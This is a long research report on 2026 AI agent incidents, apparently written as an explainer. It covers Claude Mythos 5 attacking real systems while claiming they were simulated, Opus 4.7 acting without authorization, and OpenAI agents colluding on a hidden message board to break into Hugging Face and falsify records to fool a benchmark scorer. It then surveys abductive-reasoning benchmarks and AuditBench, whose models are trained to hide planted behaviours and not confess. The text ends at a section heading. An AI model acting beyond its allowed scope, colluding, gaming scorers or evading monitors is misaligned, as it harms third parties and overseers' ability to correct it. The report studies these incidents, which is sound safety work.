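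The July and September explanations partly concern different questions. The misconfiguration explains why the models attacked real systems rather than simulated ones, but not why they continued after there were signs that the systems were real. However, the explanations conflict over whether Mythos 5 reasonably believed it was in a simulation and whether that belief led to the attack.

### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

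Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had been unable to recognize the real internet. It showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the outputs as coming from a real system for only three actions, about 1%. It described them as simulated for 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real for the remaining 27%.

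This is good evidence that the model could recognize signs of a real system, but the gap overstates its bias. The separate instances were asked directly, while the figure for the run counts only what the model wrote unasked. They also had not seen the prompt, and its assurance that everything was simulated would change how anyone read an ambiguous output. The same comparison for the internal research model is fairer because it covers a stretch in which that model was debating whether the internet was real. Its separate instances judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

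If the situation was misleading enough to excuse Mythos 5, it should have misled other models too. Anthropic gave eight other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and sampled the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples, the lowest rate, while most of the others held back in more than half. However, the other models may have abandoned the plan more readily because they had not written the transcript themselves.

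Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout, so the share should have risen if the model was following the evidence.

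The early answers weaken the July explanation because they suggest that Mythos 5 could recognize the risk when it made its decision. They do not prove that the risk influenced the decision, since a question can prompt a thought the model would not otherwise have had.

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 doubted that it was in a simulation and hid its doubts. When Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. In other cases, when the model admitted a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying it was certain there was no harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. At least one answer in each contradictory pair cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. But Anthropic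 found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the promise of privacy may have suggested that there was something to admit.

Tools that read the model's activations also provide some evidence about this hypothesis. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, a natural language autoencoder's description contained a sign that the environment was real. Other descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that such a phrase may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt.

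Despite its regret about July, Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It seems safer to give the most weight to comparisons in which only the evidence the model saw changed. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results, and says these comparisons depend less on the grader's calibration than a single percentage does.

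### Whether the belief controlled the action

The July explanation implied that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated. If so, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic edited the transcript to add signs that the internet was real, then resampled the model's next five turns. In runs resampled from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the added signs raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs.

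A stronger edit, one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, did change the behavior. Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Its belief about the host evidently mattered once no doubt was left, and both results make sense if the model went ahead whenever it could still suppose that the target was simulated. A driver who brakes only when certain that someone is in the road is reckless, even if the driver thinks the road is probably empty. Reviewers therefore don't need to settle exactly what Mythos 5 believed to call its behavior reckless.

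Järviniemi and colleagues got a more worrying result when they studied the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a real open-source project. In long runs, compaction replaces the full record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to suggest that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the researchers added a section telling it not to.

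The position of a warning may explain why Anthropic's single line worked better. That line was in the most recent output, while the institute's was part of a long summary. Anthropic tested the effect of position with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
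| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic interprets this as momentum, meaning that the model continued partly because it had already been continuing. Another explanation is that a reminder has less effect as more turns follow it, whatever those turns contain. Researchers could distinguish the two by filling the gap with turns unrelated to the attack. The reminder should then keep its effect if momentum is the cause, but lose it at the same rate as before if distance is the cause.

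The answer affects how to prevent similar incidents. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. A rule at the start could influence the model before it chose a plan, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and the table gives little reason to expect a model to keep following an early instruction for that long.

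### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 was itself trying to explain anomalies. When it met bot protection on PyPI, it remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It took the year 2026 on the systems it reached as proof of staging, and the automated security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors. By then its hypothesis was that the simulation was detailed enough to contain whatever it found, so no observation could count against the hypothesis.

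Bayes' rule shows why such a hypothesis should still have lost. Suppose that the model began by giving a probability of 98.9% to an ordinary simulation, 1% to a real connection left open by mistake, and 0.1% to a near-perfect replica of the internet. It then makes ten observations, each twice as probable on a real connection or in a replica as in an ordinary simulation. If the observations are independent given each hypothesis, then

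$$P(\text{real}\mid E)=\frac{0.01\times2^{10}}{0.989+0.01\times2^{10}+0.001\times2^{10}}\approx84\%$$

The replica hypothesis ends with a probability of about 8%. It predicts the evidence as well as the real connection does, but it started out one-tenth as probable and stays that way. Mythos 5 in effect gave the replica the high probability that the ordinary simulation had before the evidence ruled it out.

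A simulation was a sensible first guess. The prompt supported it, and Anthropic notes that many of its training environments really are simulations. The abduction failed later, when the model didn't test its guess or seriously compare it with the possibility of a misconfigured network. Testing might not have helped, though. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

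Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar slant in Mythos 5's arguments about the maintainer. Every argument they judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some slant is expected, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be clearly invalid. A more informative finding is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, which makes lack of ability a poor explanation for them.

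Reasoning like this can also mislead overseers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. With the reasoning visible, it made much the same inference as Anthropic's reviewers had in July, concluding that the action was innocent because the model said the internet was simulated.

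### Different causes in the other incidents

Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation, since it openly recognized that its target was real. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made little difference. The model engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of samples without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those samples the model only read data and changed nothing. A firmer note in the user's message reduced it to zero.

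These edits suggest that Opus 4.7 believed the attack was authorized, though it had little basis for that belief. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but it always conceded that it didn't when Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether that covered a real company's systems. In replays of key moments, it raised the question of authorization in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. A warning that the internet is real might have stopped Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7 already knew that.

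The research model's incident shows the danger of basing an explanation on a single run. In July, Anthropic emphasized that its newest model had stopped when it recognized a real target, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic later resampled the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time ($1-0.945^{10}$). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

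Evidence that the target was real did contribute to the model's decision to stop, because it never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one. When new instructions allowed the model to end a task that had become impossible, it did so in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was offline.

A fourth incident supports the idea that being unable to quit contributed. Anthropic found it only in August, having missed it in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model broke into a third party's system after failing to reach its target by other means. It tried to give up seven more times. Nobody has yet studied this run as closely as the others.

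### The search for a root cause

A root cause analysis looks for the condition underlying an incident's immediate cause, so that fixing that condition prevents similar incidents. The immediate cause of the Claude incidents was the open internet connection, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them. But similar incidents can happen without an accidental connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

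Anthropic therefore looked for the origin of biased reasoning in the model's training. If reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, had directly encouraged biased reasoning, the behavior should have become more common during training. Instead, mild forms fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes to 2.0%. Anthropic cautions that these mild forms, such as finding a loophole in the rules, may be largely unrelated to the severe form in the incident.

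A more specific possible cause was the excuse that a harmful act is acceptable in a simulation. In some training tasks on mock websites, Mythos 5 used this excuse for reckless or dishonest acts. The rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Claude Opus 5 ended higher on the same measure, at about 0.21%, but behaved much better in Anthropic's replications of the incidents, so the rate in training is not a sufficient explanation.

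The strongest lead is that Anthropic left some training out of the released model. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some environments that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Later, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through training, using a broader set of these environments. The new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the checkpoint.

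This experiment tested the training itself, and it is good evidence that more of these environments would have helped. It doesn't show where the bias came from, because adding environments could reduce a bias that had some other cause. This measure of bias alone also can't explain why Mythos 5 did so badly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher average score for biased reasoning, but it took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs in a simulated capture-the-flag task, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Greater persistence or skill may have made the same bias more dangerous. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

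The newer models' better results also have more than one possible explanation. In the same simulated task, severely harmful actions fell to 31% of runs for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In the UK institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, while Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic suggests that better training caused the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of samples.

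### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the motive reported at the time was to steal solutions to the benchmark. This is an obvious explanation for why an agent would break into a site that holds data about its test.

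In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

The break-in fits either motive, so the evidence for distinguishing them comes from earlier events. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could already produce the answers their tasks required. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers in the intended way. Many were confident that the intended way was impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimate that it is for roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs. Agents that already had the answers would gain little by stealing them, but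 records of other runs on Hugging Face might have revealed how the scorer made its decisions.

Storing the answers more securely would help prevent theft, but these agents would still have the same reason to attack. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, would address the revised motive more directly. Anthropic's research model gave up readily when it had permission, which is some evidence that giving agents a way to report impossible tasks would help.

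The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They first had about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion, and later received 1,196 from agents that had used the message board. Transcripts selected for signs of an intrusion are a poor sample for finding out why it began, because they may leave out agents that had worked only on the earlier projects. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised their report after both return visits.

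The investigators' explanation still depends heavily on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that Anthropic had trusted too much in July. They were not allowed to run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test its motives with counterfactual edits. The agents' words are more credible here because the agents were writing to one another to get work done, and their actions fit what they wrote. But at least 7% of the transcripts contained false records agents had created, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. AI agents of uncertain reliability also did much of the reading.

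A motive for the group doesn't explain why each agent took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, many soon after discovering it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents knew that the attack was out of scope and unethical but wanted to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. This case fits the earlier definition of misalignment more clearly than the Mythos 5 case, where what the model knew is still disputed.

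### What a review should ask

METR proposed a set of questions for reviews of serious incidents soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. As The Decoder reports them, some concern what happened, such as which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. Others concern how far the behavior might extend and how training produced it. The two reviews answered these unevenly:

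| METR's question | Claude incidents (Anthropic) | Hugging Face attack (Wijk and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents try to deceive people? | No attempt to conceal evidence | Agents tried to falsify records, apparently to fool the scorer |
| Did separate instances collude? | No, each worked alone | Yes, on a large scale |
| Might they do something worse in other circumstances? | Partly tested in simulations | Outside the agreed scope |
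| Did training cause the behavior? | Investigated, with no single root cause found | Outside the agreed scope |
| Would the planned fixes address the cause? | Some evidence from further training | Outside the agreed scope |

The gaps reflect the access each group had. Anthropic could study its own training data, but it was judging its own model. The investigators at OpenAI were independent, but they had agreed to seven questions that did not cover training, and OpenAI cut some details of the research model's training and use from the published report. METR's proposal would let independent outsiders run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared.

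An earlier framework, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), divides the causes of incidents into system-related factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious instructions in an agent's surroundings, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. By this division, Anthropic's July explanation was mostly contextual, the September one was mostly cognitive, and the search for a root cause was for a system-related factor. All three kinds can contribute to one incident, so finding a misconfigured network is no reason to stop investigating the model.

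The framework also lists records that investigators need, including logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times before they could work out the order of events across more than a thousand agents.

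METR has agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents. Anthropic promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend. The UK institute is also giving METR its own transcripts of Mythos 5. By early December 2026, METR had not published a review of the Claude incidents, so the September explanation had not been independently tested. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate assessment based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, without the access promised for the incidents.

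## How well do language models reason abductively?

AI agents did much of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, and Claude Mythos 5 went wrong in its own incident partly because it kept an early explanation despite growing evidence against it. Both cases show why it matters how well language models reason abductively in general before anyone relies on them to explain another model's behavior. Researchers have tested this mainly on short stories, medical cases and software failures, where someone already knows the right answer.

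### What the tests ask for

In the simplest tests, a model chooses the better of two explanations. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gives an example from ART, a widely used dataset of such tests. Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone started ringing during a performance. The phone is the right answer because the ringing is what they would need to cover up.

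ART also has a version in which the model sees only the two observations about Alec and has to write what happened in between. This is closer to an overseer's problem, because the operator of a misbehaving agent isn't given a list of explanations that includes the correct one.

Other tests make the model ask for evidence. In DDXPlus, a medical dataset, a model can question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis, and the patient's replies come from a recorded questionnaire. A model that learns of a cough might ask about fever or recent travel, and it does badly if its questions don't help distinguish between the likely diseases.

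Researchers can test how a model revises its explanations by giving it evidence in a fixed order. In an adapted version of AthenaBench, a cybersecurity dataset, the model has to identify the group behind a set of attacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, usually four at a time, about the attackers' profile and motivation, their techniques, and documented incidents, and it names a group after each batch. The model can't request evidence, so its wrong answers can't result from asking poor questions.

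### AbductionBench

Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) combined 27 existing datasets from ten fields into one benchmark, *AbductionBench*. In 21 of the datasets the model gets all the evidence at once, in five it has to ask for it, and in one, AthenaBench, the evidence arrives in stages. They drew 50 items from each dataset and tested eight models, four of them small enough to run on local machines. The table gives percentage scores for the four larger models and the smallest one when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

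| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.5-27B | Qwen-3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two explanations (ART) | 88 | 94 | 91 | 90 | 65 |
| Write a diagnosis for a described case (MedCaseReasoning) | 62 | 54 | 49 | 42 | 8 |
| Ask for clinical findings, then diagnose (VivaBench) | 52 | 58 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Request system data, then identify a cloud fault (Cloud-OpsBench) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
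| Name the attacker as evidence arrives (AthenaBench) | 30 | 44 | 26 | 20 | 0 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first row and close to zero on the second, so the rows are not directly comparable. Comparing two versions of the same dataset, ART, helps a little. Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy was 84.5% for choosing an explanation and 38.2% for writing one. But a language model marked the written answers against one reference explanation, and "Alec sneezed loudly" might explain the scene at the fair just as well as the phone. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the model's verdicts but did not systematically measure how often they were right.

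A diagnosis leaves less room for equally good answers. An overlapping group of researchers, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), surveyed work on abduction in language models and ran some tests in *Wiring the 'Why'*. GPT-5.4 placed the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.7% of DDXPlus cases when it ranked a supplied list, but in 63% when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself. The model can evidently select many explanations that it doesn't generate.

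Choosing between short explanations may not take much reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice without generating text. It scored 88% on e-CARE, a dataset of everyday causes, and hardly any language model did better. But on the long mystery stories of True Detective, it scored 36%, compared with 73.3% for the best language model.

### Asking questions and changing one's mind

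In the tests where models chose their own questions, a judge marked each question as relevant or irrelevant to the true answer. The share of relevant questions fell as the investigation went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of this decline occurs because models stop asking once they find the answer, which leaves only the harder cases. Even so, most late questions in long investigations were irrelevant. Only 35% of investigations opened with a relevant question, and those ended correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. A relevant first question may have led to the answer, or it may only show that the model already understood the case.

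The AthenaBench results look worse. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group after every batch of evidence. The reported scores imply that about 326 runs began with a wrong answer, and only 7 of those (about 2%) ended with the right one. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer more often, in 48% of its runs, but never reached the right group.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form first. The models may instead have known too little about these groups for more evidence to help. A fresh copy of the model given all the evidence at once should do better if anchoring is the problem, but not if the model lacks the knowledge. The benchmark ran AthenaBench only in stages, so it did not make this comparison, but an overseer could easily do so for any assistant that has followed an incident from the start. Salimi and colleagues also ran each case only once,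 with the models' built-in reasoning switched off for these tasks, or set to the minimum for Gemini. An overseer would probably leave reasoning on, so the 2% may be too pessimistic.

### Does longer reasoning hurt?

In the same dataset, answers with longer written reasoning were less accurate. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. Gemma-4-31B did well only when it wrote several steps, but its accuracy also dropped in the longest traces on long inputs.

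It would be a mistake to conclude that models should think less. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, and they could produce this pattern even if extra reasoning always helped. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a model writes short reasoning for 90% of those and long reasoning for 90% of the hard ones. On easy questions it is right 90% of the time after short reasoning and 92% after long. On hard questions the figures are 40% and 50%. Overall, its accuracy is then

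$$\text{short: } 0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.40=85\%$$

$$\text{long: } 0.1\times0.92+0.9\times0.50\approx54\%$$

Long reasoning looks 31 points worse, even though it improved the model's chances on every kind of question. Comparing answers within one dataset, or among inputs of similar length, does not remove the problem, because questions of the same length can differ widely in difficulty.

Arthur has evidence that models write more on harder questions. He gave 160 ART items to eight models and to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Every model wrote more reasoning on the items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after adjusting for item length. He then ran GPT-OSS-20B on the same items at low and high reasoning effort. High effort raised its score from 28 to 36 out of 52 on the third of the items that people found hardest, but made no clear difference on the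 easiest items.

That result comes from one small model on one kind of question. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in software fault-finding, raising the reasoning effort of two GPT-6 models changed accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long. In a third experiment, AbductionBench compared results with and without a request for written reasoning on the tasks that supply all the evidence at once. The request raised Qwen-3.5-4B from 13.3% to 68% on a set of logic problems but lowered GPT-5.6-Luna from 76.7% to 64.7% on proposing mechanisms in materials science. This comparison, unlike the correlation with length, shows that written reasoning can hurt performance on some open-ended tasks.

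Arthur's results also matter to overseers who plan to check a model's explanations themselves. The models scored between 82.5% and 89.4%, and people scored 78.8%. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that DeepSeek R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. Some of those items may have a doubtful official answer, and the participants were trying to be quick. But if people and models tend to accept the same wrong explanations, a human reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct than it seems.

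### Abduction compared with deduction and induction

*Wiring the 'Why'* pools results from three earlier studies and finds a median accuracy of 80% on deduction, 42.5% on abduction and 28.8% on induction. The pool mixes models, prompts and datasets, and the questions were not matched for difficulty, so the gaps could reflect how hard each kind of question was.

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* matches deductive and abductive questions more closely by building both from the same sentences. In the deductive version, everything in the bag was white and these balls were in the bag, so the balls are white. The abductive version swaps the last two statements. Given that everything in the bag was white and these balls are white, the model should propose that they were in the bag. The model can choose a hypothesis, its negation, or "Neither is a good explanation".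 Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 72% on deduction and 42% on abduction.

GPT-4 got none of the abductive questions where "neither" was right, which made up half the set, and 83% of the others. The questions it missed test something narrower than whether a model can admit that no explanation fits, because in each of them one option follows from the observation without explaining it. For example, if everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy and these cakes were made there, then the cakes must be spicy, but their being spicy doesn't explain where they were made. GPT-4 seems to have chosen the option that followed. An assistant that did this in an incident review might offer a consequence of the monitor's deletion, such as a gap in the logs, as the reason for deleting it.

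The same test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an inference by whether its content is believable. Some of the test's rules agree with common sense ("All people that had a fun time are smiling") and others contradict it, like the one about spicy cakes. GPT-4 answered 31 of 66 questions correctly with believable rules and 23 of 66 with unbelievable ones. The difference is small, but all four models did better with believable rules, with and without worked examples. In oversight, this bias could lead an assistant to pass over a true explanation because it sounds odd.

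These older results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and the study capped answers at ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Even with that cap, eight worked examples raised the larger Llama model's score to 75% overall and 63% on the "neither" questions, so much of the difficulty may have been in understanding the task. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the survey's own tests, scored 42.9% on True Detective, below the human average of 47%, while the best model in AbductionBench reached 73.3% on a different sample of the same mysteries. Arthur's models are older than those in AbductionBench, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models that none of these studies tested.

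### Does it matter whether the reasoning is real?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models only appear to reason abductively. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then settle on the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer, but on their account the model is continuing a text as such texts usually continue, with no grasp of cars and no way to check its answer. They add that a model tends to give an explanation even where a careful person would ask for more information, which they call "over-abduction". They respond to the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests by arguing that the models have seen many similar problems and can fail when the format changes.

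The argument relies heavily on the fact that models predict the next token. That fact describes what models are trained to do, but it doesn't specify what computation they do to predict well. The experiment on state capitals described earlier suggests that a model can work through an intermediate step instead of repeating a stock phrase, but looking up a capital in two steps is much simpler than weighing rival explanations.

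An overseer can answer that the process behind the hypotheses doesn't matter as long as they turn out to be true often enough. Floridi and colleagues come close to agreeing. They argue that when a model proposes the same hypothesis a person would, the process matters for justification but perhaps not for the content of the hypothesis. In model forensics, experiments provide the justification, so the overseer's answer works well when the assistant only proposes what to test. It works less well when nobody can rerun the incident and the overseer has to rely on the assistant's ranking of the hypotheses.

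If models mostly reproduce familiar explanations, they should do worst when the true cause is uncommon, and a good average score would hide this.

### Is the true cause on the list?

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* reports a test on 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease. The best of seven language models ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of them. Exomiser, an older diagnostic tool that isn't a language model, did so in 35.5% using the same descriptions of symptoms. Floridi and colleagues would expect this result. Exomiser's score also shows that the descriptions contained enough information to do better than the language models did.

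The usual test of a model's list of possible diagnoses is a series of difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes from hospital conferences. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes the series as the long-standing gold standard. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 such cases and ranked it first in 52%. Its first choice was therefore wrong in 48% of cases, and in about 22% of all cases the right diagnosis was not on its list. Better ranking could not have fixed these cases, which are examples of the bad lot problem. The model is two years old, and newer ones may well miss fewer diagnoses.

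Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reported in a more recent study that 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses early on. 2 Minute Medicine puts the failure rate for those lists above 80% for every model. That rate makes the results sound much worse than they are, because any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. A list could include the true disease and still fail because it left out another that a doctor should consider. The study had only 29 cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, and it tested models during 2025.

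The most encouraging results come from software fault-finding. Bi and colleagues collected 90 failures with known causes in systems made of many small services. They compared agents that had to follow a set procedure with simpler setups that let the model decide what to examine and how. With three mid-tier models, the first answer was right in 65% to 77% of cases under the simpler setups and 16% to 53% under the set procedures. With stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, the simpler setups reached 74% to 87%.

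In one case, customers were getting errors from a shopping cart service. The cart service's logs contained 43 refused connections to the inventory service before the incident and 609 during it, while successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to none. GPT-6 Luna cited these lines and correctly blamed the inventory service. An agent whose procedure has no step for reading logs would not have seen them.

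These scores are far above the best model's 10% on Cloud-OpsBench, but that test also required models to identify the type of fault, and their built-in reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum. More importantly for oversight, Bi and colleagues gave every method a list of the system's components, typically a few dozen, and excluded cases where the faulty component was missing from the data, so the true cause was always on the list. There is no such list of the reasons a model might have for deleting its monitor, so the medical results are probably a better guide to how often an assistant would miss the right reason.

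Models can also identify the faulty component without fully explaining the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) compared 5,000 attempts by AI agents to diagnose software faults with the paths the faults had actually taken. Agents that found the right component often gave an incomplete account of how the fault spread between services. When agents failed, they had often retrieved the decisive evidence but not used it. A prototype designed to address these recurring errors improved accuracy in all fourteen setups tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

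## Can AI investigators explain another model's behavior reliably?

Like the agents that look for software faults, agents that investigate other language models often find good evidence but fail to use it. Researchers can measure this by planting an unusual behavior in a model and checking whether an agent that knows nothing about the training can find it.

### Planted behaviors in AuditBench

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each show one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most responses, while others appear only when triggered. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

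Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method showed the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. The combinations of behaviors and training methods produced 56 models. The researchers report that before the training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

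The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the planted behavior. The agent investigated each target 16 times in each configuration. The table shows some of the results.

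| Extra tool | What the tool does | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper writes many opening words that the target's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
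| Petri | The agent can read 50 conversations that another automated auditor had with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations toward honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best configurations succeeded more often because a helper model wrote the inputs for the agent. When the agent had the same techniques but had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no more often than when it just chatted with the model it was investigating.

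The target's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had stricter training. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. Nobody knows which group a naturally misbehaving model would resemble, so the 58% is a poor predictor of an agent's success on one.

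The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Every target had a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A correct guess names a behavior without explaining it. An overseer who reads "This model is skeptical of AI regulation" learns what to investigate, but not where the skepticism came from or whether the model knows its developer would object.

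An agent may miss a behavior because it was weakly planted in the target model, not because the agent reasoned badly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models that accompany the benchmark. Only seven showed their behavior in more than half of their responses to trigger prompts and much more often than an ordinary Qwen model. The success rates above come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviors more often than the original Llama did.

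### Evidence that agents don't use

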